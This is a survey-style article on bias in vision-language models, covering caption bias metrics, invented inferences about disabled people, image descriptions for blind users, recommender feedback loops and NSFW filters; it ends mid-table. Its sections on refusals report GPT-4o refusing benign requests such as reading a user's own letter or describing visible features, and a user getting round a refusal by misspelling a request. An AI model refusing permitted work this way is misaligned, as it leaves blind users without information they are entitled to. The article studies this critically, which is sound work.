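Equalizer reduced wrong gender words by about 40% but had the highest LIC, a measure of bias amplification, of the nine captioning models. Hirota and colleagues suggest that training the model to get gender right also leads it to add words strongly associated with that gender, even when the picture doesn't show the things they name. If so, Equalizer got fewer people's gender wrong but added more stereotyped details, which a developer who counted only wrong gender words would have missed.

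Their claim that every captioner amplifies gender bias is less well supported. It holds for the classifier in the table, but when they used a different language model inside the classifier, NIC's LIC fell to −0.8 and another captioner's to 0.3. Equalizer scored worst with all three language models they tried. For skin colour, every captioner had a positive LIC, between 4.5 and 8.6, and Equalizer was no worse than the standard version.

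Most of the gender clues also come from captions written by people, which scored about 39, well above 25. Some of that is accuracy. If the women in a collection hold umbrellas more often than the men do, accurate captions will reflect that.

To find out how much of the bias comes from language habits, Hirota and colleagues blanked out parts of the pictures. OSCAR's machine score was 48.5 with the full pictures, 39.7 without the person, and 39.0 without either the person or the object most closely linked to gender. The researchers conclude that the language model produces much of the bias. Language habits probably explain part of the remaining 14 points above chance, but the rest of the scene was still visible, and a baseball field is a good clue for a classifier even without the player and the bat.

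### DBAC: which word led to which

LIC can't show which detail in a picture triggered a stereotype. If a captioner wrongly writes "a woman is holding a knife", it may have added the knife because the picture shows a woman, or written "woman" because the picture shows a knife. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) uses Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning (DBAC) to distinguish between these two errors.

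To measure the effect of gender on objects, they mask the gender words and train a classifier to predict the gender, much as in LIC. To measure the effect of objects on gender, they mask the object words and have the classifier predict the object. In each case they adjust the accuracy for how common the words are. For the effect of gender on objects, the bias in a set of captions is

ω = accuracy × P(object) / P(gender)

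and the final score compares machine captions with human ones:

DBAC = (ω_machine − ω_human) / (ω_machine + ω_human)

The score lies between −1 and 1, and the published figures are the score multiplied by 100. If ω is 0.50 for the machine captions and 0.40 for the human ones, the score is 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11, which would be reported as about 11.

Eight of 13 captioners had positive scores for the effect of objects on gender, meaning they relied on objects more than people did when choosing a gender word. All 13 had negative scores for the effect of gender on objects, meaning they relied on gender less than people did when choosing object words. A developer could use this result to choose training pictures. For example, if knives lead to the word "woman", adding pictures of men with knives should help.

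The LIC and DBAC metrics give opposite results on whether captioners add stereotyped objects. Both involve masking the gender words and predicting the gender, but captioners increase the bias when measured with LIC and all reduce it when measured with DBAC. DBAC's adjustment for word frequency may be part of the reason, because it lowers the score of a captioner that mentions an object less often than people do, even if its captions reveal gender just as easily.

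The two measures agree about Equalizer. Its DBAC score for the effect of gender on objects was −8.9, the highest of the 13, against −43.7 for NIC. Nair and colleagues say that Equalizer made this bias worse. This is true compared with NIC, but a negative score still means less bias than in the human captions.

They also tested whether surroundings matter more when a person is hard to see. As they covered more of the people in the pictures, the score for the effect of objects on gender in BLIP, a captioner from 2022, rose from 10.0 to 33.4, and the equivalent score for race rose from 15.6 to 31.2.

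### Current models on clear and unclear pictures

Newer models make the 2018 error much less often. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested six open models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, on balanced sets of photographs that each show one person. The gap between the error rates for women and men was less than two percentage points for every model, compared with 30 points in 2018. Part of the improvement comes from captions that use "person" instead of a gendered word, which count as correct.

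The gaps were far larger when the researchers had the models complete phrases such as "the doctor and his/her patient" for pictures in which the doctor's gender was visible. MiniCPM-o's error rate was 45 points higher for women than for men, while Phi-3.5's was 36 points higher for men. A model that writes fair captions can still be strongly biased when it has to choose a pronoun.

Xiang and colleagues mainly studied the effect of including example captions in the prompt, which users often do to set the style. Eight examples that all showed women shifted MiniCPM-o's gap on a similar pronoun task from 27.5 points against women to 27.2 against men. The effect on captions was smaller. Phi-3.5 had almost no gap without examples, but eight examples of men produced a gap of 1.9 points against women, and eight of women produced a gap of 2.1 points against men. The usual scores for caption quality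 hardly changed, so a company that monitored only those scores would miss the shift.

All of those pictures had a clear gender label. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) instead used an image generator to make 60 pictures of faceless or hidden figures for each of 15 occupations, and discarded any that revealed the figure's gender. They then asked four open models to describe what the person was doing.

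Three of the models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, called 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners male. The table shows the range of "male" answers across the four models when they were then asked to guess "male" or "female" in one word.

| Occupation | Women among US workers | "Male" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% |
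| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Make-up artist | 98% | 12–40% |

These models' tendency to label an unknown person as male seems stronger than their tendency to match gender to occupation, which would have led them to label the hairdressers female. When one model generated reasons before its answer, they included that flower shops are "typically associated with women", but the answer was still "male".

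The researchers also examined the models' internal calculations. At every layer of the network, they found the 20 words closest to each image patch in a balanced list of male and female terms. For florists and hairdressers, the patches were closer to female words in the middle layers, but this association faded or reversed near the output, while male associations did not fade. Removing the gender information from the middle layers made "female" answers less common, which suggests that the association affects the answer.

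Forcing the models to guess gender exaggerates what users would encounter. Marin-Llobet and colleagues call it a probe rather than a realistic use, and three of the four models gave neutral descriptions when free to choose their own words. The figures may also look more male than the researchers intended, since the only check was one person looking for visible gender markers. However, a test on real photographs of hidden construction workers and nurses gave similar results, so the figures' appearance is less likely to be the whole explanation.

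Like the earlier gender studies, both 2026 studies sort people or words into male and female, so they can't show how often captioners misgender trans people or how captioners describe people who are neither men nor women.

### Invented feelings in descriptions of disabled people

A model can get a person's identity right and still invent their state of mind. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) tested 15 models on 200 artificial pictures of Black and white women and men at work and leisure. They asked each model to describe the person, then repeated the request nine times, each time adding that the person might have a certain kind of disability, although the pictures showed no sign of one.

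In the paper's example, the model first describes someone working on a computer in a tidy office. After the prompt mentions a possible mental health disorder, it describes the same person as "seemingly withdrawn and tense" and adds that the lighting "may reflect emotional strain".

A language model compared each pair of descriptions and flagged new claims that had no visual basis. The table shows how often it flagged such claims for seven of the models, and how often those models refused to give all or part of a description.

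| Model | Unsupported inference (%) | Full or partial refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3 | 0.2 |
| Pixtral 12B | 76.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9 | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 36.8 | 0.1 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 41.7 |

GPT-4o's refusals improve its figure only slightly. Excluding them, it made unsupported inferences in only about 5% of its descriptions. A refusal also leaves out everything in the picture, which matters most to users who can't see the picture themselves.

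Open pity, admiration and stereotypes were much rarer than invented detail. For 11 of the models, the judge found pitying or otherwise demeaning language in less than 5% of descriptions, and the highest rate for any model was about 14%. A filter for insulting language would therefore miss most of the problem.

The prompt probably raised all of these rates, because a model told to consider a person's possible disability is more likely to comment on it. The judge saw only the text, although Panda and colleagues report that it agreed well with human reviewers who had experience of disability. The results don't show how models describe someone with a visible wheelchair or white cane. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

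Models speculated most about white men and described Black women most literally. Literal descriptions are usually more accurate, so Black women were treated better on this measure, unless the plainer descriptions also left out important details. Panda and colleagues give conflicting accounts of who received more pitying language, naming white people in one place and women, particularly Black women, in another.

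### How a wrong caption becomes a record

In a hypothetical example, a picture agency runs a captioner over its collection, and a photograph of a doctor gets the caption "An exhausted nurse waiting for a bus". The caption misidentifies the doctor and makes an unsupported inference.

The agency's search engine indexes the caption, so the photograph now appears in searches for "nurse" and "exhausted". Nobody who searches for "doctor" will see it and notice the mistake.

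A newspaper then needs a picture for an article about overworked nurses. An editor finds this one and, partly because of the caption, sees a tired-looking woman in a white coat. The editor publishes the picture with the same caption, which the newspaper archives as its own. Later readers can't tell that a machine wrote the caption and will reasonably assume that a journalist checked it.

Two years later, a patient complains about the doctor's work. A hospital investigator searches for the doctor's name, finds the article through a colleague's post that identified her, and copies the caption into the case file. The investigator knows she isn't a nurse and corrects that word, but leaves in "exhausted" because it sounds like something a witness observed, and it now counts against her.

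The wrong occupation was easier to catch because the hospital had a record to check it against, whereas no record exists of how tired someone looked at a bus stop. Unsupported inferences may therefore last longer than wrong identities, even though they seem less serious when the captioner writes them. Even if the agency corrects its caption, the old one remains in the newspaper's archive and the case file.

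The caption could also enter the training data of another model. Pinterest, for example, used captions from BLIP and LLaVA to fill gaps in its data. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (Chen, Hirota and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment, which replaced between 20% and 100% of the pictures in two training sets with artificial ones. Bias rose on some measures and fell on others. One possible reason is that the artificial faces were often blurred, which left less for a model to learn about gender or race. But the experiment kept the original captions, so it is weak evidence about the effect of recycled ones, which a captioner is trained to reproduce even when they are wrong.

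## Image descriptions for blind and low-vision people

A blind person can now photograph a letter, a tin or a friend and hear a description without asking anyone for help. Popular tools include Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI, both of which have used OpenAI's models. Be My AI is part of Be My Eyes, an app that also connects blind people with sighted volunteers. People with low vision, who have some sight but not enough for many everyday tasks, use these tools too.

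AI image descriptions have large benefits for blind and low-vision people. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes an athlete who checked on her guide dog while running on a treadmill, and a sculptor who wanted to know how his clay pieces looked to sighted people. AI descriptions also offer privacy. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans who used them, in *It's trained by non-disabled people*. When personal privacy mattered most, 56% would mostly use AI alone, partly to avoid discussing embarrassing matters with a stranger.

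When safety mattered most, 53% of respondents preferred help from a sighted person. Yet 45% would mostly rely on AI alone to read a medicine label, and more than half rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. One respondent, whose husband is allergic to peaches, used a tool that confused tinned pears with tinned peaches. Another became suspicious only because a prescription was taking far too long to finish, and phoned the pharmacy.

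Touch and memory can reveal some mistakes. In *Beyond Visual Perception*, a 2025 interview study of Be My AI users, one woman searched for an object that the app said was behind her, found nothing, and asked a sighted person, who confirmed that nothing was there. Touch cannot reveal other mistakes, such as a printed dose of 100 mg read as 200 mg.

### Two weeks of everyday use

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues measured how often such errors occur in daily life. In late 2024 they gave VisionPal, an app they had built to resemble Seeing AI, to 20 people aged 19 to 75, of whom 13 were blind and seven had low vision. For two weeks, participants photographed whatever they wanted to know about, heard a one-sentence description from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and could ask follow-up questions before rating the result. The researchers collected 551 diary entries, 446 of them with a completed survey, and compared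 the app's statements with the photographs.

About 92% of the opening descriptions had no invented or mistaken details. Participants asked follow-up questions in 68% of entries, and the answers were much worse. Of 549 questions that could be answered from the photograph, GPT-4o answered 57% correctly and 6% incompletely but without error. It gave false information in reply to 22%, refused to answer 11%, and gave no relevant reply to the rest.

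The opening descriptions had an advantage, because the model could mention whatever was easiest to see. The researchers had also limited them to one sentence to encourage questions, so users of an app with longer descriptions might ask fewer. Accuracy depended heavily on what people asked:

| Request | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Read text or graphics | 156 | 41%, including incomplete answers |
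| Identify something | 121 | 58% |
| Confirm something | 104 | 68% |
| Describe a visible feature, such as colour | 86 | 77% |

Of the questions about text and graphics, 34.6% got an answer with at least one false statement, such as a wrong address, cooking time or medication dose. This figure covers every kind of text, so it is not the error rate for doses.

It also understates how often an answer was wrong, because the 156 questions include 28 that GPT-4o refused and ten that got no relevant reply. Of its 118 answers, 46% contained an error. The researchers also left out 77 questions, of all kinds, that could not be answered from the photographs. When text was unreadable, the model tended to give a confident answer anyway. It refused to read text mostly when it treated the content as private, so users could not assume from an answer that the text was legible.

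Participants were nevertheless fairly happy, with average ratings of 4.13 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.76 for trust. In the team's earlier diary study, which used an older captioning model, satisfaction averaged only 2.76. Low ratings usually came from people who had discovered a mistake, such as a plane passenger who got the wrong seat number from the app. Another participant asked the app whether some cheese had blue mould and got the answer no, but a friend could see the mould. Without the friend, the participant might have rated that answer highly. Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of accuracy when users can't see the errors.

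All the participants had used such apps before, and the researchers told them not to base critical decisions on the answers alone. GPT-4o is more than two years old, and newer models probably read text better, but these results don't show how much better.

### Photographs taken by blind people

Blind photographers often can't see that a label is blurred or half out of the frame, so they may not know to retake the picture. Models learn mostly from pictures on the web, which rarely have such faults. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP and found that they were on average 15 percentage points less accurate on photographs by blind and low-vision people than on web pictures. The gap ranged from 6.7 to 22.8 points across versions. Some of it may be due to differences in the objects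 shown in each collection.

A second test avoided much of that problem by using only videos that 67 blind and low-vision people made of their own belongings. CLIP had to choose the right name for the object in each frame from a list of 20.

| Object | Filmed alone | Filmed among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Used by everyone, such as keys | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| Helps blind people | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Used only by blind people, such as a guide cane | 36.5% | 22.6% |

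Captions in three large training datasets mentioned disability-related objects about 16 times less often than the other objects studied, after adjustment for the number of search terms. Models trained on more data recognised both kinds of object better, but the gap stayed roughly the same.

Five example pictures of each object helped much more. Massiceti and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the five pictures and matched each new picture to the nearest average. This cut the gap between disability-related and ordinary objects from 17 points to 2 when the object was alone, but only from 25 to 15 in cluttered scenes. People could teach an app to recognise their own belongings this way, but that wouldn't help with an unfamiliar packet in a shop.

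Later generative models still have trouble with poor photographs. Garg and colleagues tested four of these models on 1,859 pictures of household products taken by blind people. A caption counted as correct only if it identified the product, brand and variety.

| Model | No faults | Any fault | Several faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
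| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Sighted people could still identify the products in the faulty pictures, so the models missed information that was there. The study left out pictures in which the researchers could not identify the product, and many with only slight faults, so 74.9% does not measure GPT-4.1's accuracy on blind people's photographs in general. The two weakest models were the ones that people can run on their own computers. Someone who doesn't want to send a picture of a prescription to a company would therefore get less reliable answers.

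Telling users to take better pictures does little to solve the problem. Two-thirds of the survey respondents who answered the question said that taking a good photograph was the hardest part. Be My AI can report that a picture is blurred, but users complained that it did not explain how to fix the blur. One wrote that many users had been blind since birth and that "how to deal with photos completely escapes us".

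### Comparing several descriptions

Some blind people check a description by running the picture through a second app. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, automated this. Their system works as follows:

1. It sends the picture and the user's question three times each to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which produces nine descriptions.
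2. Another model splits the descriptions into single facts and groups the facts that concern the same thing.
3. It writes a combined description that includes the alternatives, such as "a small side table or a nightstand", and how many responses support each.
4. It adds a short summary of what the models agree on, where they disagree and what only one of them mentions.

The method relies on models making different mistakes. Suppose three models each misread a dose one time in five, independently. All three will be wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³), while at least one will be wrong 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The user would get a warning for nearly every misreading, but also for many labels that two of the three models had read correctly. If blur causes the errors, they won't be independent, and all three models may fail on the same label.

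Fifteen blind people tried the system on nine difficult pictures and flagged claims that seemed false, speculative or a matter of opinion. They flagged an average of 0.53 claims per picture with a single description and 2.62 with the combined version, which is 4.9 times as many. That ratio does not measure how much more likely each person was to catch a given error. The counts also include mistaken flags, which rose from 5 to 13 in total, while correct flags of false or speculative claims rose from 18 to 91.

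Nine descriptions also contain more errors than one, so participants had more to find. The result shows that disagreement makes people notice unreliable claims, but it doesn't show what share of the errors they caught. Disagreement also made participants more cautious, lowering their average rating of the descriptions' reliability from 5.78 to 3.93 out of 7. That seems sensible, since the researchers had chosen pictures that models struggled with.

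Chen and colleagues allowed up to four minutes per picture but did not measure how much extra time the method takes. A plain list of all nine descriptions worked almost as well, with 2.24 flags per picture, but most participants found it too long to follow with a screen reader, software that reads text aloud. Eleven of the 15 liked the short summary best. Nearly half of the respondents to Garg and colleagues' survey already needed two to four minutes to find out what they wanted to know about a product, so the extra checking makes more sense for medicine than for all tinned food.

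Comparing descriptions from several models can't reveal a bias they all share. If all three describe the doctor at the bus stop as a nurse, "nurse" appears in the list of agreements, and a blind user has more reason to believe it.

### How to describe race, gender and disability

If the doctor sends that photograph to a blind friend, an app could describe her in several ways:

| Approach | Possible description | Drawback |
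|---|---|---|
| Name an identity | "A Black woman at a bus stop" | The model is guessing how she identifies. |
| Describe visible features | "A person with dark brown skin and a white coat at a bus stop" | The friend has to work out what a sighted person would assume. |
| Use her own words | "Me, a tired Black doctor, waiting for the bus" | She has to write it. |
| Refuse | "I can't describe people" | The friend learns nothing about her. |

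For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen-reader users who were people of colour, non-binary or transgender, or more than one of these. The participants could therefore speak both as users of image descriptions and as people who are often described incorrectly.

Nineteen participants wanted to know what people looked like when a conversation concerned race, gender or disability. One man had argued online with an activist without knowing she was a woman, and she accused him of typical male behaviour. Others wanted to find people like themselves, or to know whether the person in an advert for hair products had hair like theirs.

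However, wrong descriptions can harm the people described. Nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants said other people had significantly harmed them by misrepresenting them, as did four of the 17 people of colour. The Seeing AI app described one participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, sometimes as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man.

All 25 participants preferred to be described in their own words. If the describer couldn't ask them, 24 thought visible details were more appropriate than identity labels. A description could mention skin tone instead of race, clothes and hairstyle instead of gender, and a white cane instead of a disability.

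Describing visible details has problems too. One participant asked what "medium skin tone" means to somebody who can't perceive colour. Some transgender participants wanted descriptions to state their gender correctly, and two participants thought sighted describers should share any assumptions they make about identity. Models also get visible details wrong. *Beyond Visual Perception* reports that Be My AI described one woman's hair as short when it was in a ponytail hidden from view.

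Self-descriptions avoid guessing but are often missing or incomplete. Only three of Bennett and colleagues' participants regularly mentioned their race, gender and disabilities when posting pictures for people they knew, and a photograph of a stranger comes with no self-description. Relying on whoever posts the picture to describe it doesn't solve this. *Accessibility of Profile Pictures* (Mott, Tang and Cutrell, 2023) found mismatches between what sighted people would write about profile pictures and what screen-reader users want to know.

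The participants disagreed about whether AI should describe these characteristics. Six supported releasing such features despite their errors, nine wanted companies to fix the problems first, and ten doubted that the features were appropriate at all. One supporter said, "I favor something rather than nothing." But 24 wanted people to have control over how AI describes them, including the power to opt out.

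These interviews took place before chatbots could describe pictures, but Be My AI users later raised similar points. One enjoyed hearing that a friend was East Asian. Another objected when the app called someone "an old woman" because of her grey hair, and suggested "a woman with grey hair" instead. Describing visible features seems the best default for strangers, because it informs the user with less guesswork. An app should use people's own words if they have described themselves.

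### How companies have handled faces

Apps have differed widely in how they describe people. In 2021, Seeing AI sometimes gave an age and gender, while most other automatic descriptions left out race, gender and disability, according to Bennett and colleagues. Be My AI later gave users in *Beyond Visual Perception* descriptions that included gender, estimated age and ethnicity, though it described one woman with short hair only as "a person".

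In the diary study, OpenAI's GPT-4o was inconsistent about describing people's appearance. It repeatedly refused to identify gender or eye colour for one participant, but described two others' own appearance to them. Another participant accidentally got round the restriction by misspelling a request. The researchers' instructions for VisionPal included no rules about faces, so the inconsistency came from OpenAI's model or service.

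Chen and colleagues also tested the models with pictures of people. GPT-4o replied, "I can't help with identifying or describing people in images." Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave vague answers that mentioned "well-defined eyebrows" and "a fair complexion".

GPT-4o's reply treats identifying people and describing them as the same thing, although the risks differ. An app that identified strangers from their faces would let users find out who people were without their consent, which a company has good reason to prevent. Describing someone's grey hair tells a blind user only what sighted people nearby can already see.

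Be My AI gave fuller descriptions than GPT-4o in these tests, although it also used OpenAI's technology. The app's own instructions or a different version of the model may explain the difference. The tests show how the products behaved in 2025 or earlier and do not establish what OpenAI or Be My Eyes permits in late 2026.

### When refusing does more harm

Restrictions meant to protect people can harm blind users. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that developers' safety rules create artificial barriers to information that blind people may have no other private way to get. In their study, GPT-4o transcribed one participant's letter about salary payments but refused to read similar personal details for another. Refusing to read a letter addressed to the user protects nobody, and the user may have to show it to a neighbour instead.

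This argument is convincing for private documents and for visible features such as hair and clothes. It is weaker for guesses about a stranger's race or gender, because much of the harm from a mistake falls on the person in the picture, who may also belong to a marginalised group. That person still has an interest in being described accurately, even though blind people need the information. An app can meet much of that need by describing what is visible and saying when it is guessing.

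A wrong answer about medicine can be worse than none. Some of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed had turned to sighted people or to ScripTalk, a system that identifies medicines by radio tag. Apps should still read medicine labels, because some bottles have no tag and some people don't want a volunteer to see their prescription. But when an app can't read a dose, it should tell the user and offer these alternatives rather than guess.

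## Recommendation and content filtering

A recommender selects what to show people who haven't typed a query. For pictures, it compares embeddings much as image search does, but it is also trained on what users click, so its past recommendations affect later ones. Many sites also run a filter that removes pictures it scores as sexual or unsafe, however well they would have ranked.

### From a picture to a feed

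Suppose the doctor sells hospital scrubs online and models them herself. Whether shoppers see her listing depends on five steps:

1. The shop's software turns each item into an embedding. Walmart's system, which Giahi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VL-CLIP*, describe, crops the picture to the product, has a language model tidy up the description, and feeds both to a version of CLIP that the company trained further on its own goods.
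2. The software picks candidates, which are items whose embeddings lie close to the item a shopper is viewing, or to a combination of the items the shopper has clicked on. Silva, Juneja and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Online Matters*, say that this stage cuts millions or billions of items to somewhere between 100 and 1,000.
3. A ranking model orders the candidates by how likely the shopper is to click on, save or buy each one.
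4. The site applies its business rules, such as paid placements, and displays the top of the list.
5. The company records what shoppers do and retrains its models on those records.

A vision-language model is used mainly in the first two steps, but it can also be used in others. *VLM4Rec* (2026) describes a system in which a generative model writes a description of each picture, and the system uses these descriptions for matching. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) used data from Amazon's Prime Video to test generative models that reordered a short list of candidates themselves.

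Bias can enter at every step, and often the vision-language model has nothing to do with it:

| Step | Bias from a vision-language model | Bias from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | It places the doctor's picture near the wrong items | Sellers write poor titles or upload poor photographs |
| Candidates | It treats the model's skin colour as part of what makes two dresses similar | The shop stocks few items from some groups |
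| Ranking | Its embeddings help to predict clicks | Shoppers avoid sellers from some groups |
| Display | A filter wrongly hides a picture | Large sellers pay for the best positions |
| Retraining | Its earlier errors affect what people could click on | So do users' prejudices and the shop's rules |

This makes it hard to trace an unequal result to one part of the system. Giahi and colleagues report that Walmart's new embeddings raised the click rate by 18.6% and the value of sales by 4.0%, but these figures are only averages, as are the gains Pinterest reported for its embeddings.

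### How a small lead can grow

Users can only click on what they see, so if the shop shows the doctor's scrubs less often, they get fewer clicks. A model that wrongly treats fewer clicks as a sign of lower quality will then show them even less. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) points to a second problem, competition between items. An item that always appears beside very popular ones will get fewer clicks than an equally good item that appears beside unpopular ones.

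An invented example shows how fast this could go. Two groups of sellers offer equally good products, but the first starts with 55% of the exposure and the second with 45%. At each retraining, the logarithm of the ratio between their shares grows by a fifth:

ln(a_new / b_new) = 1.2 × ln(a_old / b_old)

| Rounds of retraining | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 62% | 38% |
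| 10 | 78% | 22% |
| 15 | 96% | 4% |

This result depends on the multiplier. If exposure is proportional to clicks and clicks are proportional to exposure, the multiplier is 1 and the split stays at 55 to 45. The lead grows only if the system rewards past success more than proportionally, for instance by giving the most-clicked items the positions where people click most. With a multiplier of 0.8, the split would be almost even after ten rounds. The example also assumes that the multiplier never changes, that no new sellers arrive, and that the company neither tries out neglected items nor corrects the imbalance.

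Companies sometimes correct for uneven exposure in their recommendations. *Finding Interest Needle in Popularity Haystack* (2025) reports that, when choosing candidate videos to recommend, a video service adjusted for how much exposure each was likely to get. Over-recommended content fell by 40%, and users remained as engaged as before. The test concerned popular and unpopular videos, not groups of people.

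The most relevant recent experiment on people used text. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had stated their race, gender and other characteristics in a survey. Three language models repeatedly chose ten posts to recommend out of 100. When the models received only the text, Black authors' share of the chosen posts was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points lower than their share of the rejected ones. After the researchers controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features, the gap remained statistically significant for only one of the three models.

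Adding likes, retweets and follower counts to the models' input generally widened the differences between groups, whereas adding information about who the authors were changed little. So a company can't make such a recommender neutral just by removing people's race from its input. The models weren't retrained during the experiment, so it shows how past popularity affects a ranking but not how much a feedback loop would amplify that effect.

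### Whose pictures people see

The best field evidence on pictures comes from Pinterest. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) quotes a 17-year-old girl who wrote that she had to type "black" if she wanted to see people of colour. The paper also describes the feature that shows similar pictures after a user clicks on one. Before Pinterest changed it, users who clicked on a picture of someone with very light skin mostly saw more people with very light skin, while those who clicked on a picture in the darkest of four skin-tone ranges saw a more even mixture.

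In spring 2023, Pinterest ran an experiment on about 640,000 users in six countries. Half of them got a more balanced range of skin tones when they clicked on fashion pictures. For these users:

- Pictures in the two darker ranges appeared 33% more often, although the lighter ranges still made up over 70% of what they saw.
- Saves of pictures in the darker ranges rose by 15%.
- Total saves hardly changed. The estimate was a rise of 0.5%, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 4%.
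- Among users who had sought out darker skin tones before, total saves rose by about 11%.

The last result is the most interesting because it suggests that the old system had been failing people who wanted something else. The 15% is less impressive, since people will save more of whatever they see more of. The paper reports that users also saved a larger share of the pictures showing darker skin when it analysed each request separately. That is hard to reconcile with the totals, in which saves rose by less than half as much as appearances.

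These results are out of date because Pinterest launched the change for everyone in May 2023. The paper also doesn't say that the old feature used a vision-language model. To isolate the effect of such a model, a company would have to swap the embeddings while keeping the items, users and ranking rules the same, then compare whose pictures people saw with each set of embeddings.

Two other studies concern sellers. *Generating with Fairness* (2025) finds that items with missing pictures or text get less exposure in recommenders that use both. *Beyond Relevance* warns that models which judge items by their appearance may favour professional photographs over those of smaller creators and sellers. Poorer sellers could plausibly lose exposure this way, and the doctor's home-made pictures of her scrubs would be at a disadvantage. But *Beyond Relevance* only anticipates the effect, and *Generating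 with Fairness* doesn't compare social groups.

### Search by skin tone or body type

Software that recognises skin tone can also help people find pictures of others who look like them. By 2023, Pinterest let users narrow their results by skin-tone range and hair pattern, and in March 2024 it announced a similar tool for body types. Pinterest (2024) said that people who used the body-type tool had a 66% higher engagement rate per session than people who hadn't, but those who chose to use it may have been more engaged to begin with.

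The company's experiments are better evidence. Silva and colleagues describe one from October 2020, in which Pinterest filled the first page of beauty and fashion searches by taking pictures from each skin-tone range in turn. The share of searches that showed all four ranges near the top rose by 250%, and engagement rose slightly. A later method balanced variety against how useful each picture was likely to be. When Pinterest tried it on related products in 2022, variety was slightly lower than with the first method, but clicks and saves rose by more than 5%.

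*Designing Inclusive Platforms* also reports a test of body types on about 840,000 users. Three times as many requests returned all four body-type ranges, and total saves stayed the same.

Both uses need software that sorts bodies into categories, and this sorting can itself go wrong or cause offence. Silva and colleagues sensibly distinguish between labelling the skin tone visible in a picture, which Pinterest does, and working out the user's own ethnicity, which it does not try to do.

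### Stereotyped suggestions to users

A recommender can also insult its users. Herlihy and colleagues at Pinterest classify how this can happen when a company adds generative models to a recommender. They separate tasks that a user starts, such as a search, from tasks that the company starts, such as captioning its pictures. In user-started tasks, the system may demean users, guess their characteristics wrongly or ignore characteristics they asked it to consider. In company-started tasks, the model's text may not fit the picture because it hides something unpleasant, invents something or draws undue attention to somebody's identity.

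Herlihy and colleagues wrote prompts for such tasks, ran them on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, and published some of the outputs. The table separates what a model wrote from the harm they expect to follow.

| Prompt | What the model wrote | Anticipated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion products for "25, trader, Citadel" | A list that included a men's watch | A woman trader feels stereotyped |
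| Searches related to "food for tall women" | One about "maintaining healthy weight" | Unwanted diet advice in later results |
| Searches related to "outfits for women 50+", without mentioning age or sex | "classic wardrobe staples for timeless style" | Results that ignore what she asked for |
| Describe a group of women with various skin tones | Praise for their "diverse skin tones", with no similar remark about another group of women | People feel singled out |

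The third example is a warning to well-meaning developers, because the instruction that caused the problem was there to prevent offence.

Herlihy and colleagues chose the examples and give no rates, so the outputs show that these models can make such mistakes, but not how often. Some differences between outputs may also be due to chance. GPT-4o told a traveller called Ali to "verify" his documents and one called Michael to "organize" them, but a second run might have swapped the verbs. None of the outputs comes from a working product, and Herlihy and colleagues did not measure how users reacted.

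Most of the prompts contained no picture, as in other work on this question. Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, found significant differences in what language models suggested to people of different genders and races. Herlihy and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which names associated with Black people led a recommender to suggest cheaper restaurants. Models that also take pictures probably have similar biases, but these studies don't measure them.

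### Photographs wrongly flagged as sexual

Early pornography filters measured how much of a picture was skin, according to *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024). Many newer ones are built on CLIP. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three NSFW ("not safe for work") filters that researchers and developers had used on datasets or on the output of image generators. The first is an older kind of image classifier. The second passes CLIP's embedding of a picture to a small network that scores it from 0 to 1, and flags anything above 0.7. The third flags a picture if its embedding is too close to any of 17 sexual or otherwise unsafe concepts, which the filter's developers have not disclosed.

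The researchers ran the filters on pictures they considered harmless, some from a broad web collection and some from COCO, a set of everyday photographs used to test captioning models. The table shows the percentage of these pictures that each filter flagged.

| Filter | Women, web | Men, web | Women, COCO | Men, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifier | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| CLIP with a small network | 18.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
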